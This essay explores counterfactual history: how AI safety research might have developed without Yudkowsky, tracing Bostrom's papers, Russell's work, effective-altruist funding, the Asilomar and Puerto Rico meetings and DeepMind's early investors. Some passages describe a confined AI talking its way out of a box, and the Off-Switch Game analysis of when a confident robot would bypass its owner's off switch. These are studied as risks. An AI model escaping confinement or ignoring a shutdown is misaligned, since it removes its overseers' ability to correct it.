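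From 2001, however, Bostrom's papers no longer show what he would have written without Yudkowsky's influence. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which he first circulated in 2001, defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom listed ways humanity might end suddenly, roughly in order of likelihood, and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills them by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculator. He referred readers to a draft of Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for further analysis.

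Yudkowsky's influence is plainer in Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence's top goal should be "friendliness", and cited Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. He also cited the AI-box experiments as preliminary evidence that a confined machine could talk its way out. He gave the example of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories, and argued, much as Omohundro did four years later, that a machine with a friendly top goal would keep that goal.

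Yudkowsky may have borrowed some of the ideas that Bostrom appears to have taken from him. In the same paper, Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. The following year, Yudkowsky published Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which rests on much the same idea.

Bostrom also concluded in the paper that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that somebody would probably build it sooner or later, and that once it existed it could protect people from other dangers, such as wars fought with nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both. Yudkowsky had by then decided that he must stop trying to build superintelligence until he knew how to make it safe. Without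 him, Bostrom might have founded a field that put more weight on building superintelligence before other dangerous technologies.

### The orthogonality thesis in full

Fourteen years after the exchange, Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) named the claim he had made to Yudkowsky and defended it at length. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system can use this skill to pursue any goal. The same planning ability that could find a cure for malaria could also find the quickest way to count the grains of sand on a beach. One can therefore picture intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, on which almost every point represents a possible agent.

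He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can alter itself will not stay intelligent for long.

The main objection, which Yudkowsky made in 1998, is that a sufficiently intelligent being will discover what is right, and that whoever truly believes something is right will want to do it. One reply comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral truth and still not be moved to act on any of them.

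But Bostrom did not want to rest the thesis on a disputed theory of human motivation, so he gave three ways it could be true even if Hume's theory was false. Moral beliefs might motivate an agent, but a strong enough desire for something else could override them. Perhaps an agent could be extremely intelligent without acquiring the kind of belief that motivates. Or perhaps engineers could build a powerful planner with nothing like human beliefs and desires, and give it any goal they liked.

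Bostrom was concerned with what a powerful system would do, and a machine devoted to counting sand could transform the world whether or not philosophers would call it fully rational. He illustrated this with an example from Derek Parfit, the Oxford moral philosopher. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning how to get what he wants.

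Bostrom's argument for the orthogonality thesis is strong partly because its conclusion is limited. It concerns which minds are possible, not how likely any particular way of building an AI is to produce a dangerous one. Someone could accept every step and still think that engineers will usually end up with machines that share their values. Bostrom noted that the thesis does not imply that it is easy to give a machine a goal of one's choosing. It does imply that we can't rely on intelligence to bring good motives with it. To show that bad or careless goals would be dangerous, he needed instrumental convergence, for which he credited Omohundro's work on drives.

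Bostrom could have worked out most of this in 1998. He had already separated recognising the good from being motivated by it, and Hume and Parfit were standard reading for a philosopher. Without Yudkowsky, he might have published the thesis later or under a different name, but he probably would still have published it.

### How Oxford came to pay for it

In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, this was the largest gift the university had ever received. Bostrom, already a postdoctoral fellow there, had heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. Former staff say Bostrom captivated Martin at a dinner, though Bostrom says there was no single turning point. A small part of the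 money paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, enough to fund a few researchers for three years.

Yudkowsky has no part in this account. Martin knew Bostrom directly, had put him in a documentary, and wanted to fund research on the future in general. The institute would very probably have opened when it did without Yudkowsky, unless his absence had changed Bostrom's career in some way, which nobody has suggested.

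Bostrom's Oxford institute did not open as an institute for AI safety, and it would not have done so in Yudkowsky's absence either. In its first years the staff worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, including an EU-funded project on cognitive enhancement. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist whom Bostrom knew from the Extropians, wrote with him about what it would take to copy a human brain into a computer. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which covered asteroids, nuclear war and totalitarianism as well as AI. Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI. Bostrom could have written it himself, but the choice of Yudkowsky suggests that the two divided the work, with Yudkowsky's institute concentrating on AI and Bostrom free to study other subjects.

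According to Ough, the institute turned towards AI in the early 2010s, when machine learning began to advance quickly and the staff wound down most of their work on enhancement. Its researchers were then among the first to run experiments on alignment as well as theorise about it. This shift depended on progress in AI, and could have happened without Yudkowsky as long as that progress continued.

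Oxford gave the subject respectability but was an awkward place to study it. The philosophy faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and let people follow their curiosity. One administrator calculated that getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails. The university stopped the institute from hiring in late 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. Bostrom was not a natural organiser, either. In his 2021 resignation letter, his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Without Yudkowsky, the field's first institution might have been one whose university could stop it from hiring.

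### Whose ideas are in *Superintelligence*?

Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks in general when the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. It became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that Elon Musk and Sam Altman praised. Many people outside the Extropians' old circle first encountered the argument there. One critic dismissed the book as Yudkowsky's work with an Oxford logo added. A defender of Bostrom replied by citing the 1998 exchange in which Bostrom explained an early form of the orthogonality thesis to Yudkowsky. Both were partly right, because some chapters owe more to Yudkowsky than others.

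Yudkowsky's influence is strongest in Bostrom's chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated on *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI might improve itself so fast that it outpaced the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it might, while Hanson expected improvements to come from many places and to spread. Several terms and arguments in the chapter come from Yudkowsky's side of that debate. One is the idea of an overhang, a stock of resources, such as idle computers, that an AI could suddenly exploit once it had the right software.

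Bostrom made the question more orderly by proposing that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it (optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). If people do all the work at a steady rate and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If the system does the work, and its contribution is proportional to its intelligence, growth is exponential, and each doubling takes as long as the last. If each gain also makes the next one proportionately easier, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the next would take six months and the one after that three, and the total would never exceed two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), though in practice some physical limit would intervene.

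The formula doesn't settle the debate, because Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about the quantities that go into it. Bostrom also didn't need the debate to reach his conclusion. In 2003 he had already written that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, citing Vinge and a discussion that Hanson edited. Yudkowsky gave him a more detailed account of how this could happen.

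The book also discusses Coherent Extrapolated Volition at length, as one way to avoid having to list every human value. Much of the rest of the book did not originate with Yudkowsky. The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good, and the argument that AIs with different goals would pursue many of the same means is largely Omohundro's. Bostrom had asked by September 1998 whether a machine could outwit its keepers, had presented an early form of the orthogonality thesis to Yudkowsky that December, and had defined existential risk by 2002.

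Without Yudkowsky, Bostrom would probably still have written a book on catastrophic risks with a chapter on AI. It is much less certain that AI would have become the subject of the whole book by 2014. Rapid progress in machine learning gave him one reason to expand the chapter. Another, presumably, was that he could draw on more than a decade of work, much of it by people whom Yudkowsky's institute had paid or brought together. With less material, the book would probably have been thinner or come out a few years later. A delay would have mattered because the book reached wealthy and powerful readers just as companies were beginning to invest heavily in AI.

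### From global poverty to AI

Bostrom's institute was also connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The movement later became one of AI safety's main sources of money and staff. One of Bostrom's early recruits was Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher. Ord had read Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child should also spend the price of the coat to save a child far away. He pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he talked for five hours with a graduate student, Will MacAskill, and the two founded Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their income to effective charities.

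Ord and MacAskill first focused on poverty. The movement later gave more weight to the long-run future, for reasons that Ough traces to Parfit, the economist John Broome and Bostrom. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that the future could contain so much happiness that even a short delay in reaching it would be an enormous loss. Extinction would be a far greater loss, so anyone who accepts the argument has a strong reason to work to reduce existential risk. MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, two leading philosophers of the movement, later cited the paper in their case for putting the long-run future first.

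Money came through Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities. He went on to lead Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, do much of their giving. Karnofsky discussed AI risk with Carl Shulman, the researcher who had earlier helped to change Omohundro's mind. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky asks Yudkowsky whether MIRI's work is likely to directly affect how AI turns out, and whether its strategy is aimed at the right people. Yudkowsky answers that he has never had much hope of handing a set of results to some random AI project thirty years later, because the project would already have to be far more worried about safety than any he could then see. By the second half of the 2010s, Open Philanthropy had made AI risk one of its priorities, and it became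 the largest donor to Bostrom's institute.

People in the field disagree about how much of this would have happened anyway. In one online discussion, a researcher guessed that AI safety would be "somewhat but not incredibly different" without Yudkowsky, though probably worse overall. In the researcher's view, Bostrom and Shulman were already talking about the danger, Shulman and Karnofsky would still have met, and the early effective altruists would have come across the arguments and accepted them somewhat more slowly. The researcher thought the field's ideas might even be better by now.

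Another participant doubted the part about effective altruism. The movement had grown out of three earlier communities: LessWrong, GiveWell, and the circle around Ord and MacAskill in Oxford. With different founding communities, it could have developed a very different culture and priorities, and it might not have taken up AI.

The disagreement is partly about whether the arguments were enough to persuade effective altruists, or whether the movement also needed members who already believed them. Ord's career suggests that arguments alone worked slowly. He was close to Bostrom from the institute's early years, yet the charity he helped to start in 2009 still aimed to help people in poor countries. But he was eventually persuaded, and published a book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, in 2020. Effective altruists also prided themselves on following arguments to uncomfortable conclusions,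 and Bostrom was making his argument in the same city.

Shulman's role is weaker evidence than it looks, because by early 2008 he already belonged to the circle around Yudkowsky's institute. To count his talks with Karnofsky as a route independent of Yudkowsky, one would have to show that Shulman would have taken up the subject without that circle. He may well have, but no dated text from before his contact with Yudkowsky has come to light.

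Effective altruism would probably have adopted AI risk without LessWrong, but later and with less conviction. If Open Philanthropy had waited to fund safety research until language models made the danger easier to see, researchers would have lacked their largest funder for several years.

### What the recruits say

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people to find out what had brought people into this work. Most of them worked on risks to the long-run future or were interested in doing so. The survey was by invitation, and according to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the foundation and its advisers mostly chose people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good, favouring those who had become involved fairly recently. The questionnaire took about two hours, and Open Philanthropy designed it with advice from the leaders of some of the organisations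 it asked about, including MIRI and Bostrom's institute.

The respondents first described, without prompting, what had most increased the good they expected to do, and picked the four most important factors. They then rated 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places connected with effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave an item 1 point if it had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and subtracted the same amounts for hindrance. Finally, respondents named the three items that had helped them most.

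Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writings were both in the top group, along with Bostrom's institute, Singer's writings, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and local and university groups. The second group, which did very well on some measures and less well on others, included LessWrong, OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. No item received more than 10% of the points. Books, blogs and other writings received 20–30% of the credit given to the 34 items, and organisations received 60–70%.

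These figures make Bostrom and Yudkowsky look about equally important, but the survey's categories understate Yudkowsky's influence. The survey asked people to keep his essays separate from LessWrong, which grew out of them, and it listed the old and new versions of the site as two items. Someone influenced by Yudkowsky through the forum, the workshops and the essays would have divided the credit among all of them. Bostrom's influence was split only between his writings and his institute.

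Bostrom and Yudkowsky also seem to have reached people at different stages. Open Philanthropy found that about 4% of its survey respondents had first encountered these ideas in a class at school or university, and fewer through Bostrom's work. Its respondents were somewhat more likely than those in a larger survey of effective altruists that year to have arrived through LessWrong or *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published online. Bostrom's books and papers apparently influenced mainly people who were already interested. Without Yudkowsky, those people would have had to become interested in some other way.

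Some of them would have. Thirteen of the 217 said they discovered two sources separately, often LessWrong and effective altruism, or Bostrom and effective altruism. Nobody asked about this directly, so the true number is probably higher. Without one source, these people would still have had the other, unless Yudkowsky had helped to create that one too.

This makes it hard to judge from the survey how the field would have developed without Yudkowsky. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people in the field say his essays brought them in. If 30 of the 40 would have read Bostrom a year later, the field would have lost only 10 people without Yudkowsky. But if LessWrong had also supplied much of Bostrom's audience, the field might have lost 60, including people who never mentioned Yudkowsky. The survey answers would be identical in both cases. Respondents can guess what they would have done if they had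 missed a particular essay, but they can't easily say who their friends and employers would have been, or what they would have read, if its author had never taken up the subject.

The sample also has gaps. Rose describes the results as "primarily data about success stories". They include little about people who turned away and nothing about those who might have joined a field with a different founder. There may have been many such people, since respondents reacted negatively to organisations and writings connected with LessWrong more often than to the others. Most of the influence the survey recorded dates from 2015 to 2018, when the field already existed. The foundation that ran the survey was also funding many of the organisations on the list, and it knew who had given each answer.

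Testimony from individual researchers has similar weaknesses. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a 2024 appeal for donations from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, quotes John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. Wentworth would not be surprised if most of the people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of one post by Yudkowsky, which announced that MIRI had little hope left. He based this on occasional conversations with newcomers. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period and would have led many people to look for writing on the dangers of AI even if Yudkowsky had written nothing.

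The researcher in the "null string" debate who doubted they would have noticed the danger alone was answering the harder question of what would have happened without Yudkowsky. They were unsure how much attention they would have paid to alignment at all. This is one person's guess, but it goes against their interest, since researchers usually like to think they would have seen the point unaided. The researcher did not say that only Yudkowsky could have shown it to them. Bostrom made the same case in his papers, though someone outside philosophy was much less likely to come across those than a popular blog about how to think.

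## Stuart Russell and academic AI research

Bostrom wrote mainly for philosophers, who could not build a safe machine themselves. Academic AI researchers seemed better placed to start the field on their own, because they knew how the machines worked and had laboratories, doctoral students and government grants. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, came closest to doing so. He wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig, and when Yudkowsky was in his mid-teens, Russell was already asking in print what would happen if AI succeeded.

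### "What If We Do Succeed?"

Russell took the question from David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The critics are dismayed, because they have been more interested in beating one another than in finding the truth. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) that he realized one could ask the leaders of AI much the same thing. He and Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes but came to no firm conclusion.

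In the late 1990s, Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture". He got the impression that most of his colleagues had no interest in the long-term effects of AI, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). So he was thinking about these effects before he could have got the idea from Yudkowsky. But he did not yet believe they might be catastrophic, and he continued with other research.

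Some of that research later mattered for alignment. In 2000 Russell and Andrew Ng, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, it watches somebody's behaviour and tries to work out what rewards would explain it. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell gave the example of a household robot that sees its owner get out of bed, make coffee and then seem happy. The robot should conclude that people value coffee in the morning.

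Inferring goals from behaviour is difficult because many different goals can explain the same behaviour. If the owner values nothing, making coffee is as good as any other way to spend the morning, so that explanation fits the evidence perfectly. Ng and Russell therefore preferred explanations in which the observed behaviour serves the goal much better than the alternatives would.

They offered inverse reinforcement learning as a way to model animal and human behavior, and to teach machines skills such as driving, which are easier to demonstrate than to define. They did not present it as a safeguard against superintelligence. In February 2014 Russell told GiveWell that the main obstacle to research on AI risk was the lack of a technical framework. A year later he recommended the method, which he had helped invent fifteen years earlier, as one way for machines to acquire human values. He proposed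 this use only after he became worried about AI risk.

### What changed Russell's mind

Russell and Norvig had certainly come across Yudkowsky's work by the third edition of their textbook, dated 2010. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* records that they raised the concern of whether people could guarantee that what they created was "really Friendly AI", and cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro. In a later chapter they discussed six risks of AI, giving a paragraph or two to each of the first five, which included unemployment and too much leisure. They gave three and a half pages to the sixth, that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race, according to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013). They described Yudkowsky's challenge as designing checks and balances for AI systems that change over time, but one reader on LessWrong thought this was not what Yudkowsky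 meant.

Reading Yudkowsky did not immediately convince Russell that AI posed a serious danger. By his own account, the people who took the danger seriously in 2010 were mostly outside AI research, and by 2013 he was convinced that it was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He doesn't name anyone who persuaded him. In early 2014 he gave GiveWell two reasons for no longer putting the subject off: progress had sped up in many parts of AI, and companies could now earn billions from small improvements. By then he was also on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and he cited Bostrom's paperclip argument. In 2015 he told Quanta Magazine that "the community" had gradually refined its arguments, and that the most convincing one was about a machine that is extremely good at pursuing a goal that isn't quite right.

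Russell's timing therefore seems to owe most to progress in AI, and his argument owes a good deal to Bostrom and the people around him. He could have found the argument elsewhere. Wiener had published it in *Science* in 1960, and Russell now often quotes him. Russell had been asking since the 1980s or 1990s what would happen if AI succeeded, so without Yudkowsky he would probably still have become alarmed once it began to succeed. He might have needed a few more years, and he would have found fewer people ready to help.

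Russell tried out his ideas in November 2013 on an audience of mostly retired people at an art gallery in south London. He asked them to imagine a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He said there would be pandemonium, yet people had hardly reacted to the prospect of superintelligent machines. In April 2014 he and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published a newspaper article with the same message, prompted by the film *Transcendence*.

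Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, with a grant of about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Longterm Wiki. Open Philanthropy's interest in AI risk came partly from both Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's circles, so the centre is weak evidence of what Berkeley would have funded on its own.

### A machine that lets people switch it off

Russell's most distinctive idea came to him on the Paris Metro. *AI and Uncertainty* dates it to a winter evening in 2014, when he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on his way to a choir rehearsal. As he told de Quetteville in *Will AI rule the world?*, it occurred to him that the purpose of AI must be to improve human experience, but AI doesn't know what good human experience is.

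AI researchers had long built machines that were unsure about the state of the world, but they had assumed that the machine knew its objective. "We forgot uncertainty about the objective," Russell said in Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*. When a passenger asks to go to the airport, a taxi driver knows without being told that this doesn't permit running over pedestrians to save time, but a machine that took the request as its complete objective would not know this.

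In their 2016 paper *The Off-Switch Game*, Russell, his doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues used this idea to model a robot with an off switch. The robot is considering an action but does not know what the action is worth to its owner. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the owner its plan and wait. If it waits, the owner, who knows what the action is worth, either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

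Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the owner and a 20% chance that it is worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, the owner will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Waiting is better than acting at once by 2 because the owner prevents a 20% chance of losing 10.

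The robot's goal is to do what its owner wants, so if the owner reaches for the switch, the robot learns that its action was probably a bad one. Nobody has to give it a wish to be switched off or a special value for being off, which caused the trouble with the coffee machine.

The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 10 × *e* = 8 − 10*e*. When the owner is wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth 7, which is better than the 6 from acting. If the error rate rises to three in ten, waiting is worth only 5, and the robot acts without asking. The two options are equal when *e* is 20%, the same as the chance that the action is bad. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot will defer only to somebody who makes fewer mistakes than it would make by going ahead.

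The robot will therefore defer less as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8, and waiting for an owner who errs 2% of the time is worth 9.7. If it is certain, it gains nothing by consulting even a perfect owner, and it loses by consulting anyone who might make a mistake. This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but dangerous if the designers left something out of its model of what people could want, because it may then become certain of the wrong thing and ignore the switch. Ryan Carey, a researcher at MIRI, later worked through cases of this kind. Yudkowsky objected that a capable enough machine would eventually learn all it could about people's preferences, and would then have no further use for their corrections.

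"The Off-Switch Game" takes its problem, whether a robot will let people switch it off, from Omohundro and from an earlier paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and others on machines that accept correction. Its solution uses the value of information, a standard part of decision theory, and Russell's work on inferring goals. Without Yudkowsky, a Berkeley group could have worked out the mathematics quickly, but it is less clear that anyone there would have thought the problem worth a paper.

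### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008, while Russell was still undecided, a panel of leading AI researchers considered the long-term future of their field. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. The panel is the best available evidence of how AI researchers responded when they examined the question themselves.

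AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. Russell, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro were not among them. But some participants had worked on closely related problems. Ng had developed inverse reinforcement learning with Russell, and Etzioni had called in 1994 for a first law of robotics.

The members divided into three groups, on long-term outcomes, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. They talked by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, at the end of February 2009. The chairs chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. But the chairs thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium on very fast-moving experiments, whereas AI researchers openly described their own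 progress as somewhat disappointing.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. The group on long-term outcomes suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also thought more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a study of how likely one was.

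This could have started a research programme, but nobody took it further. Six of the panellists and the two chairs presented their findings in an hour-long session at an AI conference that July (IJCAI, 2009). The interim report came out in August. Five years later, Tom Dietterich, one of the panellists, said that the meeting had been interesting but had not produced many concrete results (GiveWell, *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*, 2014).

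The simplest explanation is that the panellists did not think the problem was urgent, in which case they might sensibly have left it to the next generation of researchers. Another member, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, still thought in 2014 that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He was more worried about computer viruses and privacy, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014).

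Those who were interested also had little to gain by pursuing it. Dietterich said that funding agencies preferred research that made AI more capable. Russell thought his colleagues were busy with more immediate problems, and that some took talk of risk as an attack on their field. All the panellists had other jobs, and the panel did not hire anyone. Yudkowsky's institute was small and had little standing, but its staff worked full time on this one subject.

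Yudkowsky may also have put academics off. In his 2015 slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". But the only futurist he and Horvitz named in their 2009 report was Ray Kurzweil, a singularity enthusiast, and they attributed most of the fear to novels and films. Academics would have had these reasons for embarrassment even without Yudkowsky. The panel also met partly because of public excitement about the singularity, so with less excitement it might not have met.

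By 2015 Selman had changed his mind, and he thought a good fraction of AI researchers had too. He attributed the change to technical progress, since machines were starting to see and hear after more than fifty years of effort, and researchers could connect them to existing methods of planning and reasoning. This suggests that researchers would have grown more concerned in the 2010s regardless of what Yudkowsky did.

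But concern did not necessarily lead to work on catastrophe. In early 2014 Horvitz proposed that Stanford University host a hundred-year study of AI and its effects on society, with a new report every five years. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) described the plan and listed eighteen possible topics, from privacy to neuroscience, of which loss of control was one. Horvitz expected the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work to keep outweighing the concerns some people had raised. The study's first panel reported in 2016 that it had found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

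Horvitz's study is probably the closest known example of what academic AI would have built on its own. It was well organised and respectable, and it would have kept the question of control under discussion. But it funded occasional reports on all of AI's possible effects on society, while AI safety needed people working full-time on one problem.

### Who made Puerto Rico possible?

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark and others had founded the year before, brought academics and outside funders together at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Russell drafted an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and was the first to sign it. Thousands of others signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers in deep learning.

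On paper, the Puerto Rico conference was an AI insiders' event. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee, including Russell, Norvig, Horvitz, Selman and the three founders of DeepMind. Yudkowsky had a minor part as one of four named panellists in a session on the intelligence explosion.

The conference's funders and organisers were closer to Yudkowsky. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided funding, and has said that he took up AI risk after reading Yudkowsky's essays. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had co-founded with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, also supported the conference. Rees had worried about human extinction for years but was dismissive of the singularity; Burden et al. note that in 2003 he put Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge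 of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it. Without Tallinn, a Cambridge centre might have concentrated on diseases and nuclear war. János Kramár, one of the local organisers, had been a visiting fellow at Yudkowsky's institute in 2010 and had run two workshops connected with it in 2014, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015).

The talks also drew on ideas from Yudkowsky's circle. By then an AI professor could use his phrase "Friendly AI" without thinking of him. Selman, for example, recommended "Friendly AI by design" in his slides and credited it to Russell.

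Some of the participants would have come to such a meeting without Yudkowsky, if somebody had held one. In 2014 Russell told GiveWell about his own plan, which was for about a dozen researchers to go on a retreat for a week or two and work out a technical framework. He expected them to need a few years to publish it and get useful results, and thought government agencies were unlikely to fund the subject before then. On that schedule, a funded research programme would have begun in the late 2010s.

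Private money made this wait unnecessary. Elon Musk, who had spoken at the conference, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants shortly afterward. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each, so Musk's gift would have funded both for five years. More than 300 groups applied for grants, requesting nearly $100 million in total. Russell received $342,727 to study how machines could learn what people value, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (2016).

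The number of applications suggests that many academics were willing to work on safety once somebody offered to pay, but we can't infer from it how many were worried about catastrophe. The letter recommended research on a wide range of subjects, including employment, law and privacy, so a researcher could sign it without believing that AI might escape human control. GiveWell could not tell how many signatories meant to endorse that concern, and thought it would be worrying in itself if they had signed without considering it.

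## DeepMind, OpenAI and the pace of deep learning

Russell and Selman took the dangers of AI more seriously in the 2010s largely because AI was improving. They could have changed their minds without Yudkowsky, but only if AI would have improved without him too. That is uncertain, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about superintelligence. Many people who imagine history without him remove his essays and his institute but assume that every AI company would still exist.

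### Where Shane Legg got the idea

Shane Legg told Patel in 2023, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed his expectations about AI around 2001, when he was a software engineer and read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that could use both more valuable, so somebody would probably find one, and that better algorithms would then make it worth buying still more computing power and data. He worked out that in the 2020s people would be able to train a machine on more data than a person takes in during a lifetime.

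Shane Legg gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he told TIME in 2023 that he had not changed his mind. The forecast led him to return to university in 2003 to study AI, and he wrote a doctoral thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence".

None of this required Yudkowsky, but the source of Legg's worries about safety is less clear. He told Patel that he had them well before DeepMind, but did not say what prompted them. By 2008 he was arguing with Yudkowsky online, and Legg's former boss, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, had known Yudkowsky since Yudkowsky was a teenager. On Halloween 2009, Legg gave a talk on superintelligence to about fifty people in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported that the talk built up to a final slide about what might happen in the early 2020s.

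Legg disagreed with the Singularity Institute's strategy. In a 2009 blog post, which *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes, he wrote that the institute seemed to trust only a single, centrally coordinated project to build a provably correct system. He compared this to betting on one horse, and a highly constrained one. He would have preferred "a kind of AGI VC company", which would back several promising teams and drop any that made no progress. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind.

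Demis Hassabis came to AI from chess, video games and neuroscience, and had never been part of the singularity community. Without Yudkowsky, he and Legg would very probably still have met at University College London and wanted to build AGI, though perhaps with less thought for safety. They would also still have needed money to build it.

### Who else would have paid for DeepMind?

In 2010 Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to Thiel, according to the blog Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, calls Thiel DeepMind's first major investor.

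Without Yudkowsky, there would therefore have been no go-between and no conference. Thiel might also have been less interested in the subject, since he was an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute (New Statesman, 2025).

Few other investors would have suited DeepMind. It planned to do basic research for years without selling anything, which made it "close to unfundable" by the usual standards of venture capital, according to Neuron Makers, an online history. But the Hong Kong investor Li Ka-shing also put money in, and Elon Musk held a small stake. Jaan Tallinn's fund joined after the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company. Tallinn would be a poor substitute for Thiel in a history without Yudkowsky, because his own interest came from Yudkowsky's institute, as he confirmed in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011).

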